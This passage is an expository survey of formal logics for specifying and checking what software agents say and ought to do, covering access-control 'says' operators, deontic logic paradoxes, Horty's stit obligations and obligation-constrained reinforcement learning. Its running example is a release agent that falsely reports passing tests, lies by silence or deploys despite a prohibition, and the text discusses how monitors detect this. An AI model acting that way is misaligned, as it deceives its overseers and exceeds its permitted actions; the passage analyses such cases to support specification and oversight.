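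The formula "A says φ" means that principal A supports φ. Unlike say(a, φ), it covers whatever follows from A's statements. The original calculus, as Abadi summarises it in *Calculi for Access Control*, gives "says" principle K and the rule of necessitation, like any box. The program that guards a file needs K because a request often follows from several statements made in separate messages. The calculus does not include "if A says φ, then φ". A policy grants that implication for particular statements, and A is then said to *control* φ.

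A second relation expresses delegation. "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too. A key can speak for its owner, and a server can speak for the user it acts for.

### A policy for deleting a file

Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, give an example with an administrator, a user called Bob and a file. Let d be the proposition that the file should be deleted. The policy and the request are lines 1 to 3:

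| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (admin says d) → d | the system trusts the administrator about the file |
| 2 | admin says ((Bob says d) → d) | the administrator trusts Bob about it |
| 3 | Bob says d | Bob's request |
| 4 | admin says (Bob says d) | from 3, by "if φ, then A says φ" |
| 5 | admin says d | from 2 and 4 |
| 6 | d | from 1 and 5 |

The system should delete the file, even though the administrator never sent a message about deleting it. In the terms of the last section, say(admin, d) is false and "admin says d" is true.

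Suppose Bob delegates the job to the release agent, a. Two statements then replace line 3: Bob says that a speaks for Bob, and a says d. Under the logic's "handoff" axiom, if a principal says that another principal speaks for it, then the other does speak for it. So a speaks for Bob, and because a says d, Bob says d. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

This kind of delegation covers every statement. If a speaks for Bob, then anything a says about any other file is Bob's statement too. Likewise, in an example from *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (Hirsch and Clarkson, 2013), a print server lets a user print by declaring that the user speaks for it, and the user can then say whatever the server can say. Garg and Abadi also present a logic in which A can speak for B only on one statement and its consequences, which is better for a software agent with one job.

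The system still trusts Bob only about certain things. In one of Abadi's examples, a delegate says that two files are good to delete, but the system trusts the principal behind the delegate about only the first. It can therefore prove that the first file is good to delete, but not the second.

Computers can check such proofs. Garg and Abadi translate their logics into a standard modal logic with a single box, and show that a program can always decide whether a request follows from a policy, although the time this takes may grow very fast with the size of the policy. Benzmüller (2008) used the translation in *Automating Access Control Logics in Simple Type Theory with LEO-II* to give these same deletion policies to a general-purpose theorem prover.

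### How one false statement can authorise everything

Line 4 of the proof used a strong principle, that if φ is true, every principal says φ. It is not in the original calculus. In classical logic, where every proposition is either true or false, adding it has a startling effect:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A says φ | assumption |
| 2 | φ ∨ ¬φ | classical logic |
| 3 | ¬φ → (A says ¬φ) | the new principle |
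| 4 | ¬φ → (A says *false*) | from 1 and 3, since φ and ¬φ together imply any contradiction |
| 5 | φ ∨ (A says *false*) | from 2 and 4 |

So either everything A says is true, or A says *false*, the proposition that is never true. Everything follows from *false*, so in the second case A says everything. A principal that makes one false statement has therefore made every request it could make. If the release agent speaks for Bob and wrongly reports a pass, it also says that the file should be deleted, and the system deletes it.

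The problem is that, in the possible-worlds model, "if φ, then A says φ" holds for every φ only if every arrow for A leads from a state back to that same state. A then says exactly what is true at a state that has such an arrow, and says everything at a state that has none.

Garg and Abadi keep the principle but use constructive logic, in which one may assert φ ∨ ¬φ only after proving φ or proving ¬φ, so line 2 is unavailable. In their models, a state represents what someone has established so far, and established facts stay established at later states. Each principal can "see" some states and not others. A says φ at a state if φ is true at every state A can see among the current state and later ones. Two states are enough to show that the collapse no longer follows. Let p be "the tests passed". At the first state, nobody has established whether p is true. At the second, later state, someone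 has established p. A can see only the second state, so at the first state A says p and does not say *false*, even though p is not yet established there.

Constructive logic is also attractive for security because its proofs contain all the evidence for granting a request. A classical proof can show that access is justified whether or not φ holds, without establishing which is the case.

Abadi writes that in a constructive logic of this kind the principle holds "apparently without annoying consequences". One such consequence remains, however, for an agent whose reports people check, because lines 3 and 4 do not depend on line 2 and are valid in constructive logic too. Once the system has *established* that the tests failed, the release agent says that they failed, and if the agent has reported a pass, it again says everything. A false report has this effect only once somebody has refuted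 it.

A weaker principle is enough for the deletion policy. Line 4 of that proof needs only that if Bob says something, the administrator says that Bob says it. Under this principle, the agent does not automatically say whatever the tests show, and the collapse does not follow even in classical logic. This can be shown with models in which each principal has a fixed, non-empty set of states, and its arrows lead from every state to exactly the states in that set. The weaker principle holds in any such model, but a principal can say something false without saying everything.

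### Worldviews and silence

In Hirsch and Clarkson's logic, FOCAL, each principal has a *worldview*, a set of formulas, and A says φ if φ is in A's worldview. The set contains everything that follows from its members, and A says φ exactly when A says that A says φ. Hirsch and Clarkson find it artificial to explain "says" by the states a principal considers possible, because programs that process requests do not consider states. A program typically starts from statements, such as the contents of signed messages, and draws conclusions from them. They prove that any possible-worlds model of the logic can be turned into a worldview model with the same valid formulas, and they used a computer to check that their proof system is sound.

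A fact can be true without being in a principal's worldview, so FOCAL does not include the principle that everyone says whatever is true. Hirsch and Clarkson think this is right for systems spread over many computers with no shared view of the facts. Leaving the principle out also solves the problem of the refuted report, because the guard can record that the tests failed while the release agent's worldview still contains only the claim that they passed.

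The paper calls a worldview a set of beliefs, but these are not beliefs in the earlier sense, because an agent can lie. If the release agent reports a pass at s2, the system adds p to the agent's worldview even though B_a p is false.

All of these systems derive conclusions from what principals have said. Many real policies also depend on what someone has *not* said. In Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues' *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023), a professor wants a PhD student to have access to a resource unless a postdoc denies it:

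¬(postdoc says ¬access) → access

In many systems, the person making a request must supply a proof, including signed certificates for anything others have said. A certificate can prove that the postdoc denied access, but no set of certificates can prove that he didn't, because there may always be another that the guard hasn't seen. A rule that lets the release agent deploy unless the reviewer has objected has the same problem.

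Cramer and colleagues therefore assume that the statements a principal has issued are a complete account of what it supports, so if something does not follow from them, the principal does not say it. A system can satisfy this assumption by storing all statements in one place. Alternatively, the guard can ask the postdoc whether he has denied access. He has no reason to withhold a "no", because withholding it would have the effect of a denial. Either way, conclusions are now provisional. If the postdoc denies access tomorrow, the student's access no longer follows, whereas in the earlier logics a new statement could only add conclusions.

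An agent can lie by staying silent. Suppose everyone knows that the release agent must report a failure within an hour. If the tests fail and the agent sends nothing, the team will believe after an hour that they passed. As van Ditmarsch notes, an omission can work as a lie where everybody knows the protocol, although philosophers have held that it is not one. A record of sent messages would not contain this lie, so a monitor must also check for messages the agent should have sent but didn't.

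### Mental states or public commitments

When computer scientists designed standard languages for messages between agents in the 1990s, they had to say what a message means. The best-known standard came from FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, and defined the message type "inform" by mental states. For agent a to inform b that φ:

- a must believe φ;
- a must not believe that b already has a view about φ;
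- the purpose of the message is that b should believe φ.

This standard adds an intention to sincere assertion, and it breaks down when the agents belong to different people. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that an outsider cannot verify whether an agent meets it. If a company's agent tells a customer's agent that a shipment has left, the customer cannot check what the company's program believes, and the program may not have beliefs at all. Because the standard depends on that belief, the customer has no way to show that the other side broke it.

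Singh and others proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent that says φ to b commits to b that φ is true, whatever the agent believes. Both sides can record the commitment when the message arrives, and the agent breaks it if φ turns out to be false. The definition can also add duties, such as giving evidence for φ when b asks or withdrawing φ when it proves wrong. The says operator fits this reading well. Cramer and colleagues assume that every principal knows exactly what every other principal says and does not say. This is reasonable for public statements but would be absurd if "says" reported a state of mind.

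Commitments can't replace belief entirely, though. At s4, the cautious agent's bluff and the assuming agent's honest error break the same commitment as a lie at s2, but the team would fix them in different ways. A lying agent needs different training or should be taken off the task, whereas an agent that makes honest errors may just need to open the log. A lucky guess at s3 violates the team's rule but breaks no commitment to the truth of the report.

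Which account is more useful depends on who is checking. The customer in the shipping example sees only messages and outcomes, so they should hold the company's agent to its commitments. The release agent's operators can inspect its context, change the log and see whether the report changes, so they have evidence, unavailable to any customer, about what the agent knew.

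## Ought and may: stating what an agent is required to do

An engineer who knows what the release agent did and said still needs a formula for what it should have done. The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, a possible-worlds version of a system that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. This is the logic of O from the first section, with the rule of necessitation, principle K, and principle D, which rules out conflicting obligations. O φ is true if φ is true in every ideal version of the present state, P φ if φ is true in at least one, and F φ if φ is true in none.

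Suppose the tests failed, the team forbids a release, and the agent deploys anyway. Let d stand for do(a, deploy). Then F d and d are both true. The logic allows this because it omits principle T, under which the two would contradict each other. With T, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Ethics*, every statement about what to do after a violation would be trivially true, because anything follows from a contradiction.

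The same issue arises in databases, where Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. A person's age never decreases, so a system should reject data showing a decrease. A borrower *should* return a library book within three weeks, but a system that rejected records of late returns could not keep track of them. It has to store the violation and can then attach a consequence, such as a two-dollar fine.

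Principle D causes trouble when rules come from different people. If one manager orders a release by Friday, another forbids any release unless the tests pass, and the tests fail on Friday, the agent has conflicting obligations. Dropping D doesn't solve this. By K and necessitation, O d and O ¬d together make every formula obligatory, because there is no ideal state left in which a formula could be false. Meyer and colleagues instead use a separate operator for each source of rules, so that O₁ d and O₂ ¬d are consistent while D still holds within each source.

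Other theorems sound wrong in English. One, known as Ross's paradox, is that if the agent ought to send a report, it ought to send the report or delete the log. This is harmless if O φ means "ideally, φ", because whenever the agent sends the report, it sends the report or deletes the log. The theorem doesn't permit the agent to delete the log. "Or" needs more care in permissions. P(φ ∨ ψ) requires only that at least one of the two is permitted, so "the agent may deploy to the test server or the live server" must be written as two separate permissions. Meyer and colleagues consider all the well-known paradoxes harmless except those about what to do after a violation.

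### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

"It ought to be that the agent approves the release" and "the agent ought to approve the release" sound alike, but one can be true while the other is false. For example, suppose the release needs approval from both the release agent a and a reviewer b. A history with the new version is worth 10, and one with the old version is worth 5. A history in which a approves and b refuses is worth 0, because the half-approved release blocks all other work.

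| History | a | b | Program goes live | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | approves | approves | yes | 10 |
| h2 | approves | refuses | no | 0 |
| h3 | refuses | approves | no | 5 |
| h4 | refuses | refuses | no | 5 |

Agent a approves in the ideal history, h1, so it ought to be that a approves. But approving is a gamble. It is better than refusing if b approves and worse if b refuses, and a has no control over b. It would be odd to say that a *ought* to take this gamble.

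Now suppose a lone approval does no harm, so h2 is also worth 5. Approving is then never worse than refusing and sometimes better, so a ought to approve. It also ought to be that the program goes live, but it is still not the case that a ought to *see to it* that the program goes live, because a can't do that alone.

### Meyer's reduction

John-Jules Meyer's logic of 1988 derives what an agent ought to do from the results of its actions. It adds to dynamic logic an atom V, which is true in states where a violation has occurred:

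- F α ↔ [α]V: an action is forbidden if every way of performing it leads to a violation;
- P α ↔ ¬F α: an action is permitted if it is not forbidden;
- O α ↔ F(not-α): an action is obligatory if not performing it is forbidden.

These operators apply to the names of actions, so "O deploy" is well formed here, although it is ill-formed in standard deontic logic. The sequence "open the log, then report" is obligatory if and only if the agent ought to open the log and, after opening it, ought to report. Both O α and O(not-α) can be true, in which case the agent will break a rule whatever it does.

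The definition of permission is weak, because P α means only that *at least one* way of performing α avoids a violation. Suppose destroying customer data is a violation and deploying sometimes destroys it. The agent is still permitted to deploy, because the data might survive. For a safer permission, an engineer can also require [α]¬V, which means that no way of performing α leads to a violation. Obligations depend on the operation "not-α", and logicians disagree about what it means, as they do about omissions.

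The same atom can express what ought to be. Alan Ross Anderson proposed in 1958 that O φ means that, necessarily, if φ is false, there is a violation. Meyer and colleagues use this to derive rules for actions from rules for states. One of their examples comes from overseas trade, where a seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership:

1. It ought to be that if the carrier has the goods, the seller has the bill. So any state where the carrier has the goods and the seller lacks the bill is a violation.
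2. After the seller hands over the goods, the carrier has them.
3. If the seller has no bill and the carrier does not hand one over, the seller still has none.
4. So a seller without a bill is forbidden to hand over the goods unless the carrier hands over the bill at the same time.

The rule in line 1 does not mention any action. Lines 2 and 3 say what the actions do, and the prohibition follows.

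### Horty's account

John Horty's account, from his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, starts from the agent's choices in stit theory and a value for each history. One choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is at least as valuable as every history the other leaves open. It *dominates* the other if the reverse does not also hold. A choice is optimal if no available choice dominates it. Then

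> ⊙[a]φ, "a ought to see to it that φ", is true if every optimal choice of a guarantees φ.

In the table above, neither approving nor refusing dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since only one of them guarantees that a approves, a has no obligation to approve. O [a]φ, by contrast, means only that a sees to it that φ in the ideal histories. If φ is "a approves", O [a]φ is true in the table and ⊙[a]φ is false. A rule for what an agent must do should therefore use ⊙.

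On this account, an agent never has to guarantee something it can't guarantee. If a collision has become unavoidable, a car's obligation to avoid it lapses. One drawback is that anything the optimal choices guarantee becomes obligatory, even if it has nothing to do with why those choices are best. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car that ought to stay in its lane because overtaking is dangerous. If staying in lane also keeps the motor's energy use within some limit, the car "ought" to keep within that limit too.

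### Obligations to somebody

Neither account records to whom the agent owes an obligation. If an agent promised Bob a release today and doesn't deliver one, it has broken a rule and also failed Bob. A directed obligation O_{a,b} φ means that a owes it to b that φ. In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld described the same relation from b's side, as a claim against a. The public commitments in the previous section are directed obligations, since an agent that reports a pass to b owes it to b that the report is true.

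Meyer's method extends to such obligations if one uses a separate violation atom for each pair, so that V_{a,b} means that a has failed b. Suppose the agent has promised Bob to deploy today and promised Carol not to. Whatever it does, one of the two atoms becomes true, and we can tell from it who has a complaint. An engineer who also wants to represent what that person may do about it has to add rules to the logic. For example, Bob can usually release the agent from its promise to him, but Carol can't release it from that promise.

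### After a violation

Rules often say what an agent should do if it has broken another rule. Suppose the tests have failed, and let n stand for "the agent sends a release notice". Lines 1 to 4 give three rules and a fact:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O ¬d | The agent ought not to deploy |
| 2 | O(¬d → ¬n) | It ought to be that if it does not deploy, it sends no notice |
| 3 | d → O n | If it deploys, it ought to send a notice |
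| 4 | d | It deploys |
| 5 | O ¬d → O ¬n | from 2, by principle K |
| 6 | O ¬n | from 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O n | from 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬(O n ∧ O ¬n) | principle D |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict line 8, although the three rules are sensible and agents do break rules. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. Logicians call obligations like the one in line 3 *contrary-to-duty* obligations.

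Giving lines 2 and 3 the same form doesn't solve the problem, because one of them then follows from another line. If line 3 is O(d → n), it follows from line 1, because the agent doesn't deploy in any ideal state. Line 1 also implies O(d → ¬n), which would be a terrible rule. If line 2 is ¬d → O ¬n, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first part is true.

The problem also remains without the rule against false notices. Suppose the agent ought not to deploy, but if it does, it ought to deploy *gradually*, to a few users at a time. Deploying gradually implies deploying, so by necessitation and K, if the agent ought to deploy gradually, it ought to deploy. If the agent does deploy, it therefore ought to deploy, which contradicts the prohibition. This version follows James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer, who ought not to kill but, if he does, ought to do it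 gently.

Meyer and colleagues give each rule its own operator. The agent ought₁ not to deploy; necessarily, if it doesn't deploy, it ought₂ not to send a notice; and necessarily, if it deploys, it ought₃ to send one. We can infer only O₃ n from the fact that it deploys. The prohibition on notices remains as O₁O₂ ¬n, which means that the agent ought not to send one in the states that are ideal by the first rule. These formulas are consistent, but nothing in the logic connects the operators, so two rules that conflict by mistake would also be consistent.

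**Time.** The deployment comes before the notice, so the obligations can belong to different states. In Meyer's dynamic logic, the agent ought not to deploy, but deploying leads to a state where it has committed a violation and ought to send a notice. In Horty's framework, the new obligation comes from the values of the histories, so it needs no separate rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car that ought to stay behind a slower one. If it moves into the oncoming lane anyway, the best histories still open are those in which it soon moves back, so it then ought to move back.

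Time does not help with the gradual deployment, because the agent deploys and deploys gradually at the same moment. Meyer and colleagues handle such cases with two violation atoms. Any deployment makes V₁ true, and deploying all at once also makes V₂ true, so a gradual deployment counts as one violation instead of two. If the notice has to go out before the deployment, their logic cannot directly express "if you do α, do β first". They write instead that it is forbidden to skip the notice and then deploy.

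### Conditional obligation

A more general approach ranks the states and replaces "if d, then it ought to be that n" with a single operator. O(φ | ψ), "φ is obligatory given ψ", is true if φ is true in all the best states among those where ψ is true. An ordinary obligation O φ is one with no condition, so it compares all the states. For the release agent, the ranking could be:

| State | Deploys | Sends notice | Rank |
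|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | no | no | best |
| t2 | yes | yes | second |
| t3 | yes | no | worst |
| t4 | no | yes | worst |

O ¬d is true because t1 is the best state. O(¬n | ¬d) is true because t1 is better than t4, and O(n | d) is true because t2 is better than t3. All three hold together even if the agent deploys.

O n doesn't follow from O(n | d) and d, though people often make this kind of inference. Here O ¬n is true, since the agent sends no notice in t1. To find out what the agent should do after it has deployed, an engineer has to use d as the condition and check O(n | d). But this condition removes the prohibition on deploying. O(¬d | d) is false and O(d | d) is true, because the agent deploys in every state compared. A monitor must therefore judge the deployment by the obligations that held before it, and the notice by those that hold given the deployment.

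An obligation may also stop holding when another condition is added. O(n | d) does not imply that the agent ought to send a notice if it deploys *and* the notice would reveal a security hole. This is sensible, but somebody has to rank the additional states.

Horty's framework has its own version of conditional obligation, ⊙([a]φ / ψ), which compares choices only by the histories where ψ is true. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress, this differs from ψ → ⊙[a]φ, which still compares all histories. The difference affects one of their own formulas, which formalises a rule the company Mobileye proposed for self-driving cars, that right of way "is given, not taken". Their first attempt requires each car to see to it that either it does not proceed or all the others have given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, it becomes obliged to make all the others give way, which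 is unreasonable.

They therefore require each car to see to it that if it has not received the right of way, it does not proceed. But this conditional is equivalent to "it has received the right of way or it does not proceed". A sliding car can't stop, so to meet this obligation it must see to it that it receives the right of way, and the problem remains. The conditional obligation not to proceed, *given* that the car has not received the right of way, would lapse when the car can't stop.

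### Defeasible rules

A defeasible rule applies unless a stronger one overrides it. Meyer and colleagues note that some of the earliest work on this kind of reasoning concerned conflicting regulations. The release agent's rules might be:

- The agent ought not to deploy.
- The agent ought not to send a release notice.
- If the agent deploys, it ought to send a release notice. *This overrides the rule against notices.*

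Once the agent has deployed, the last two rules conflict, and the one that requires a notice takes precedence. Nothing overrides the rule against deploying, so it stays in force and the agent has broken it. We can therefore infer both that the agent ought to send a notice and that it ought not to have deployed. A conditional obligation does not give both conclusions in a single step.

The tradeoff is that conclusions become provisional. Before the deployment, the rules imply that the agent ought not to send a notice, but this no longer follows once a new fact is added. Line 6 of the derivation above is now only a presumption, so principle K no longer holds without restriction.

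Someone also has to decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A common policy is to prefer the more specific rule, but this can confuse a violation with an exception. "If customers' data are at risk, the agent ought to deploy the fix" is an exception to the prohibition on deploying, so an agent that follows it has done nothing wrong. "If the agent deploys, it ought to deploy gradually" applies when the agent violates the prohibition, and a program that treated it as an exception would cancel the prohibition as soon as the agent broke it. The two rules have the same grammatical form, so their author has to mark which one is an exception.

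### Checking the obligations of a controller

Horty's account derives obligations from values, and engineers already give many automatic systems values to maximise. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that finds which obligations these values imply for an automaton, a finite set of states with actions leading between them and a weight on each transition. The value of a history is calculated from its weights, for example as their discounted sum or as the shortest time to a collision at any point in the history.

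For each action the agent can take first, the program computes the highest and lowest values that can follow. It discards any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions are the optimal ones, and a standard model checker tests whether each of them guarantees the formula. If they all do, the system has the obligation, though it may still fail to meet it.

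They applied the program to a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. If every car uses it, no collisions occur. But a single car's obligation never to collide failed in every state except the one where the car has given up trying to enter. A reckless driver without the controller can hit the car almost anywhere, so nothing the car does guarantees safety. The obligation failed even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because the condition changes which actions count as best but not what they can guarantee. Avoiding collisions is an obligation of the cars as a group.

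In a modified version, a collision was possible only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car was obliged, in the state just before a possible collision, to avoid one at the next step. Changing the weights so that not yielding was also optimal removed this obligation and gave the car permission to drive aggressively. Because the weights made careful cruising the only optimal action, the modified car also lost permission to leave the highway early, which an ambulance would need. These results help a designer who has chosen weights by trial and error and wants to know what they commit the car to.

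### Training agents to meet obligations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *policy*, which is a rule for which action to take in each state, from numerical rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action and a reward for each state. Outcomes are uncertain, so obligations in this setting usually include a probability.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapt Horty's account by comparing expected values and looking at whole policies instead of single choices. An agent ought to ensure φ if every optimal policy ensures φ. Their checker finds an optimal policy, deletes all other actions and tests the formula on the remaining model. They ran it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, which has 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Each of the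 seven obligations with reported times took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary laptop processor.

They also changed policies to satisfy a rule. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital through strong wind, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. The quickest route crosses a playground, but the rule requires the drone to avoid it with a probability of at least 0.75, which means taking a route almost twice as long. The best method adjusted the policy towards the rule whenever the probability was too low, and towards more reward otherwise. The probability settled around 0.75, and the expected reward fell from 142 to just under 120. Averaging the two adjustments instead raised the probability almost to 1 but reduced the expected reward to below 110.

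A conditional rule proved harder. It allowed the drone to cross the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, because a policy of this kind depends only on the drone's present position. The position does not record whether the drone has been inspected, so the policy could not make taking the short route depend on an earlier inspection.

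A further test used 24 random grids. The agent did not know the rewards in advance, and a "shield" blocked any action that would break a rule against collecting coins. An agent that learned only to maximise reward behind the shield would have followed the rule less than 20% of the time without the shield. Agents also trained to follow the rule did much better, but their average probability of following it levelled off below the required threshold.

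*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts from a policy that already satisfies the rule and improves it one state at a time. At each state, the algorithm considers only actions that keep the probability of satisfying the rule high enough, and switches to one of them if it increases the expected reward. Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the rule and cannot be improved by a change at any single state without breaking the rule. There may still be a better policy that can be reached only by changing the actions at several states at once.

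This happened in one of their two test models, which has only six states. The agent had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85, and the algorithm stopped at a policy that was not the best. Adding random choices helped, but even with the best setting, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The researchers knew which policy was best because they could try every policy, which is impossible for a large system.

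Horty defines an obligation as whatever the optimal choices guarantee, and both training methods depart from this. The drone's reward still favours the playground route after training, so by that reward the drone never had an obligation to avoid the playground. The retrained policy satisfies the formula inside the obligation because the engineers imposed it. Makarova and Abbas suggest that a second, unstated reward underlies the rule, and that the agent ought to maximise its ordinary reward only among the policies that are best by the second. They concede that this may be circular. If no sum of step-by-step rewards captures the rule, we need the rule itself to decide which histories are best, and the histories' values no longer explain the obligation.

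## Obligations that depend on what the agent knows

Some duties are duties to know something. A bank employs a guard to notice robberies, so if somebody is robbing the bank, the guard ought to know it. The Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist published a paradox about such duties in 1967. Let g be the guard, and let *robbed* mean that somebody is robbing the bank. Standard deontic logic then gives:

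| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O K_g robbed | The guard ought to know that somebody is robbing the bank |
| 2 | K_g robbed → robbed | what an agent knows is true |
| 3 | O(K_g robbed → robbed) | from 2, by necessitation for O |
| 4 | O K_g robbed → O robbed | from 3, by principle K for O |
| 5 | O robbed | from 1 and 4 |

So somebody ought to rob the bank. By the same argument, if the release agent ought to know that the tests failed, the tests ought to fail.

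Line 2 is hard to reject. If we replace "knows" with "believes", the derivation fails, but then a guard who believed without reason that there was a robbery would have done his duty. The other solutions reject something other than line 2.

**Lines 3 and 4.** We can block the paradox by denying that whatever follows from an obligatory proposition is also obligatory. This has a serious drawback, because we could no longer infer from "the agent ought to open the log and send a report" that it ought to open the log.

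One solution is to reject line 1, because the duty is conditional. The guard ought to know of a robbery *given that there is one*, which is O(K_g robbed | robbed). The same steps now lead only to O(robbed | robbed), which is trivially true and consistent with O ¬robbed. This duty needs the conditional operator for the same reason as the duty to send a notice after a forbidden deployment. If we wrote it as robbed → O K_g robbed, line 1 would follow again as soon as a robbery started.

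One option is to reject line 1, because the guard should know *whether* the bank is being robbed. His duty is then O(K_g robbed ∨ K_g ¬robbed), which implies only that the bank ought to be robbed or not robbed.

**The use of O for states of affairs.** *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) applies obligations only to actions. The derivation then shows, as it should, that an agent that ought to *knowingly* see to something ought to see to it. But the guard's duty is to know about the robbery, not to commit it knowingly. If we write his duty as an obligation to see to it that he knows of the robbery, the paradox returns and he would have to see to it that somebody robs the bank, because Broersen's basic obligation operator still obeys K and necessitation.

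The conditional solution is the best of these, since a robbery is already a violation and the guard's duty concerns what he should do once it occurs. It also works well when the duty is to know whether there is a robbery. If there is one, the guard cannot know that there is none, so his duty becomes a duty to know that there is one.

### Knowingly doing

An agent knowingly sees to it that φ if it knows that its own choice guarantees φ:

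K_a [a]φ

For this to work, the agent must be able to know what it is choosing. Many histories run through one moment, and the agent makes different choices on them. Broersen therefore draws the arrows for K_a between *situations*, each a moment paired with a history. An agent that is deploying can then rule out the situations in which it waits. In his logic an action takes effect in the next state, so [a]φ means that the agent's present choice guarantees φ in the next state.

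An agent does φ *unknowingly* if [a]φ is true and K_a [a]φ is false. Broersen remarks that we do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. Someone who sends an e-mail brings about many effects she never thinks of.

An agent can bring about φ and know that φ without knowingly bringing it about. Suppose a program goes live only if both the release agent and a reviewer approve it. The release agent refuses, which guarantees that the program doesn't go live, but it isn't sure that its vote counts. It also knows from a reliable source that the reviewer is refusing. Then the agent blocks the release ([a]¬live is true) and knows that the program won't go live (K_a ¬live is true), but it doesn't knowingly block the release (K_a [a]¬live is false).

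Broersen rules this case out by assuming that agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. It follows that an agent knowingly brings about anything it knows about the next state. Duijf and colleagues doubt that the assumption always holds. Game theorists usually assume that players know each other to be rational, so a player can rule out some irrational moves by the others. The assumption may also fail for software, since an agent that has read the reviewer's source code may know exactly what the reviewer will do.

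K_a [a]φ is also true if φ was settled all along and the agent knows it. Broersen gives the example of a man who is thrown off a building and kills the person he lands on. The man knows he will hit somebody but has no choice. To exclude such cases, one can add the condition that the agent knows φ was not settled, or the weaker condition that it does not know φ was settled. A passenger who infects his neighbour on a train could have sat elsewhere, but he didn't know he was ill. Neither man acted voluntarily in the sense that criminal law requires.

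### Modes of guilt

Criminal law usually requires a "guilty mind" (*mens rea*) as well as a forbidden act. The American Model Penal Code distinguishes acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Under strict liability, the person's state of mind is irrelevant. Broersen defines obligations for all of these except acting purposefully, which would need a logic of intention.

His definitions use the violation atom V from Meyer's reduction. Each has the form □(condition → [a]V), which means that any choice that meets the condition guarantees a violation. Only the condition changes:

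| Mode | Formula | The agent commits a violation if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | □(¬[a]φ → [a]V) | it does not guarantee φ |
| Strict liability, weaker form | □([a]¬φ → [a]V) | it guarantees that φ is false |
| Recklessly | □(¬K_a [a]φ → [a]V) | it does not know that it guarantees φ |
| Between the two | □(K_a ¬[a]φ → [a]V) | it knows that it does not guarantee φ |
| Knowingly | □(K_a [a]¬φ → [a]V) | it knows that it guarantees that φ is false |

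Broersen found the fourth mode, between "recklessly" and "knowingly", by writing out the possible formulas. The law has no name for it.

Now let φ be *safe*, "no failing program is live". Suppose first that the release agent can deploy alone. Deploying then guarantees *safe* if the tests passed and ¬*safe* if they failed. An agent that has not read the log can't tell which it is doing. In the last column below, the release also needs a reviewer's approval. The agent approves a program that it knows is failing, but the reviewer may still stop the release.

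| Mode | Failed, log read, deploys | Failed, log unread, deploys | Passed, log unread, deploys | Failed, log read, approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | violation | violation | none | violation |
| Strict, weaker form | violation | violation | none | none |
| Recklessly | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| Between the two | violation | none | none | violation |
| Knowingly | violation | none | none | none |

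An agent that deploys a failing program after reading the log violates all five obligations. If it hasn't read the log, its ignorance excuses it under the last two but not the first three. The last column separates the modes that concern taking a risk from those that concern certain harm. Under the first form of strict liability, an agent that approves is guilty even if the reviewer then refuses, because other people's work doesn't discharge the agent's own obligation.

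In the third column, the agent deployed a program that happened to be good, so it satisfies strict liability but violates the obligation for recklessness. In Broersen's formulas, the obligation for recklessness implies the one for strict liability and is therefore stricter, although he describes strict liability as the strictest mode because it admits no excuse about the agent's state of mind. The recklessness formula makes more sense as a ban on taking the risk, like a speed limit, than as a definition of causing harm recklessly.

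It also covers too many people. A reckless person is aware of the risk, whereas a negligent one is not but should have been. Under the S5 introspection principles that Broersen uses, an agent that doesn't know its action is safe always knows that it doesn't know, so the infected passenger would count as reckless. Broersen gives negligence the same formula as strict liability and leaves the question of what a normal person would have foreseen to outside discussion. The formula therefore doesn't excuse a person who *could not* have known, and that excuse is the main difference between negligence and strict liability.

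The obligations in the last two rows also have a loophole, because two of them do not combine into one. Suppose the agent must not knowingly break the website and must not knowingly break the payment system. It knows that its next action will break one of them, but not which. If it takes that action, it violates neither obligation, although it would violate a single obligation to keep both working. A team that uses the "knowingly" mode should therefore state the combined requirement too.

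None of the five formulas requires the agent to know the rule itself. If we replace [a]V with K_a [a]V, the obligation exists only if the agent knows it would be committing a violation. The legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse is a reason to leave this K_a out.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Horty's account of obligation, in which an agent ought to do whatever its optimal choices guarantee, uses the actual state and ignores what the agent can tell. Horty himself devised three puzzles that show the problem. In the first, Bob puts a coin on a table and hides it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, with these winnings in euros:

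| Choice | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Don't bet | 5 | 5 |

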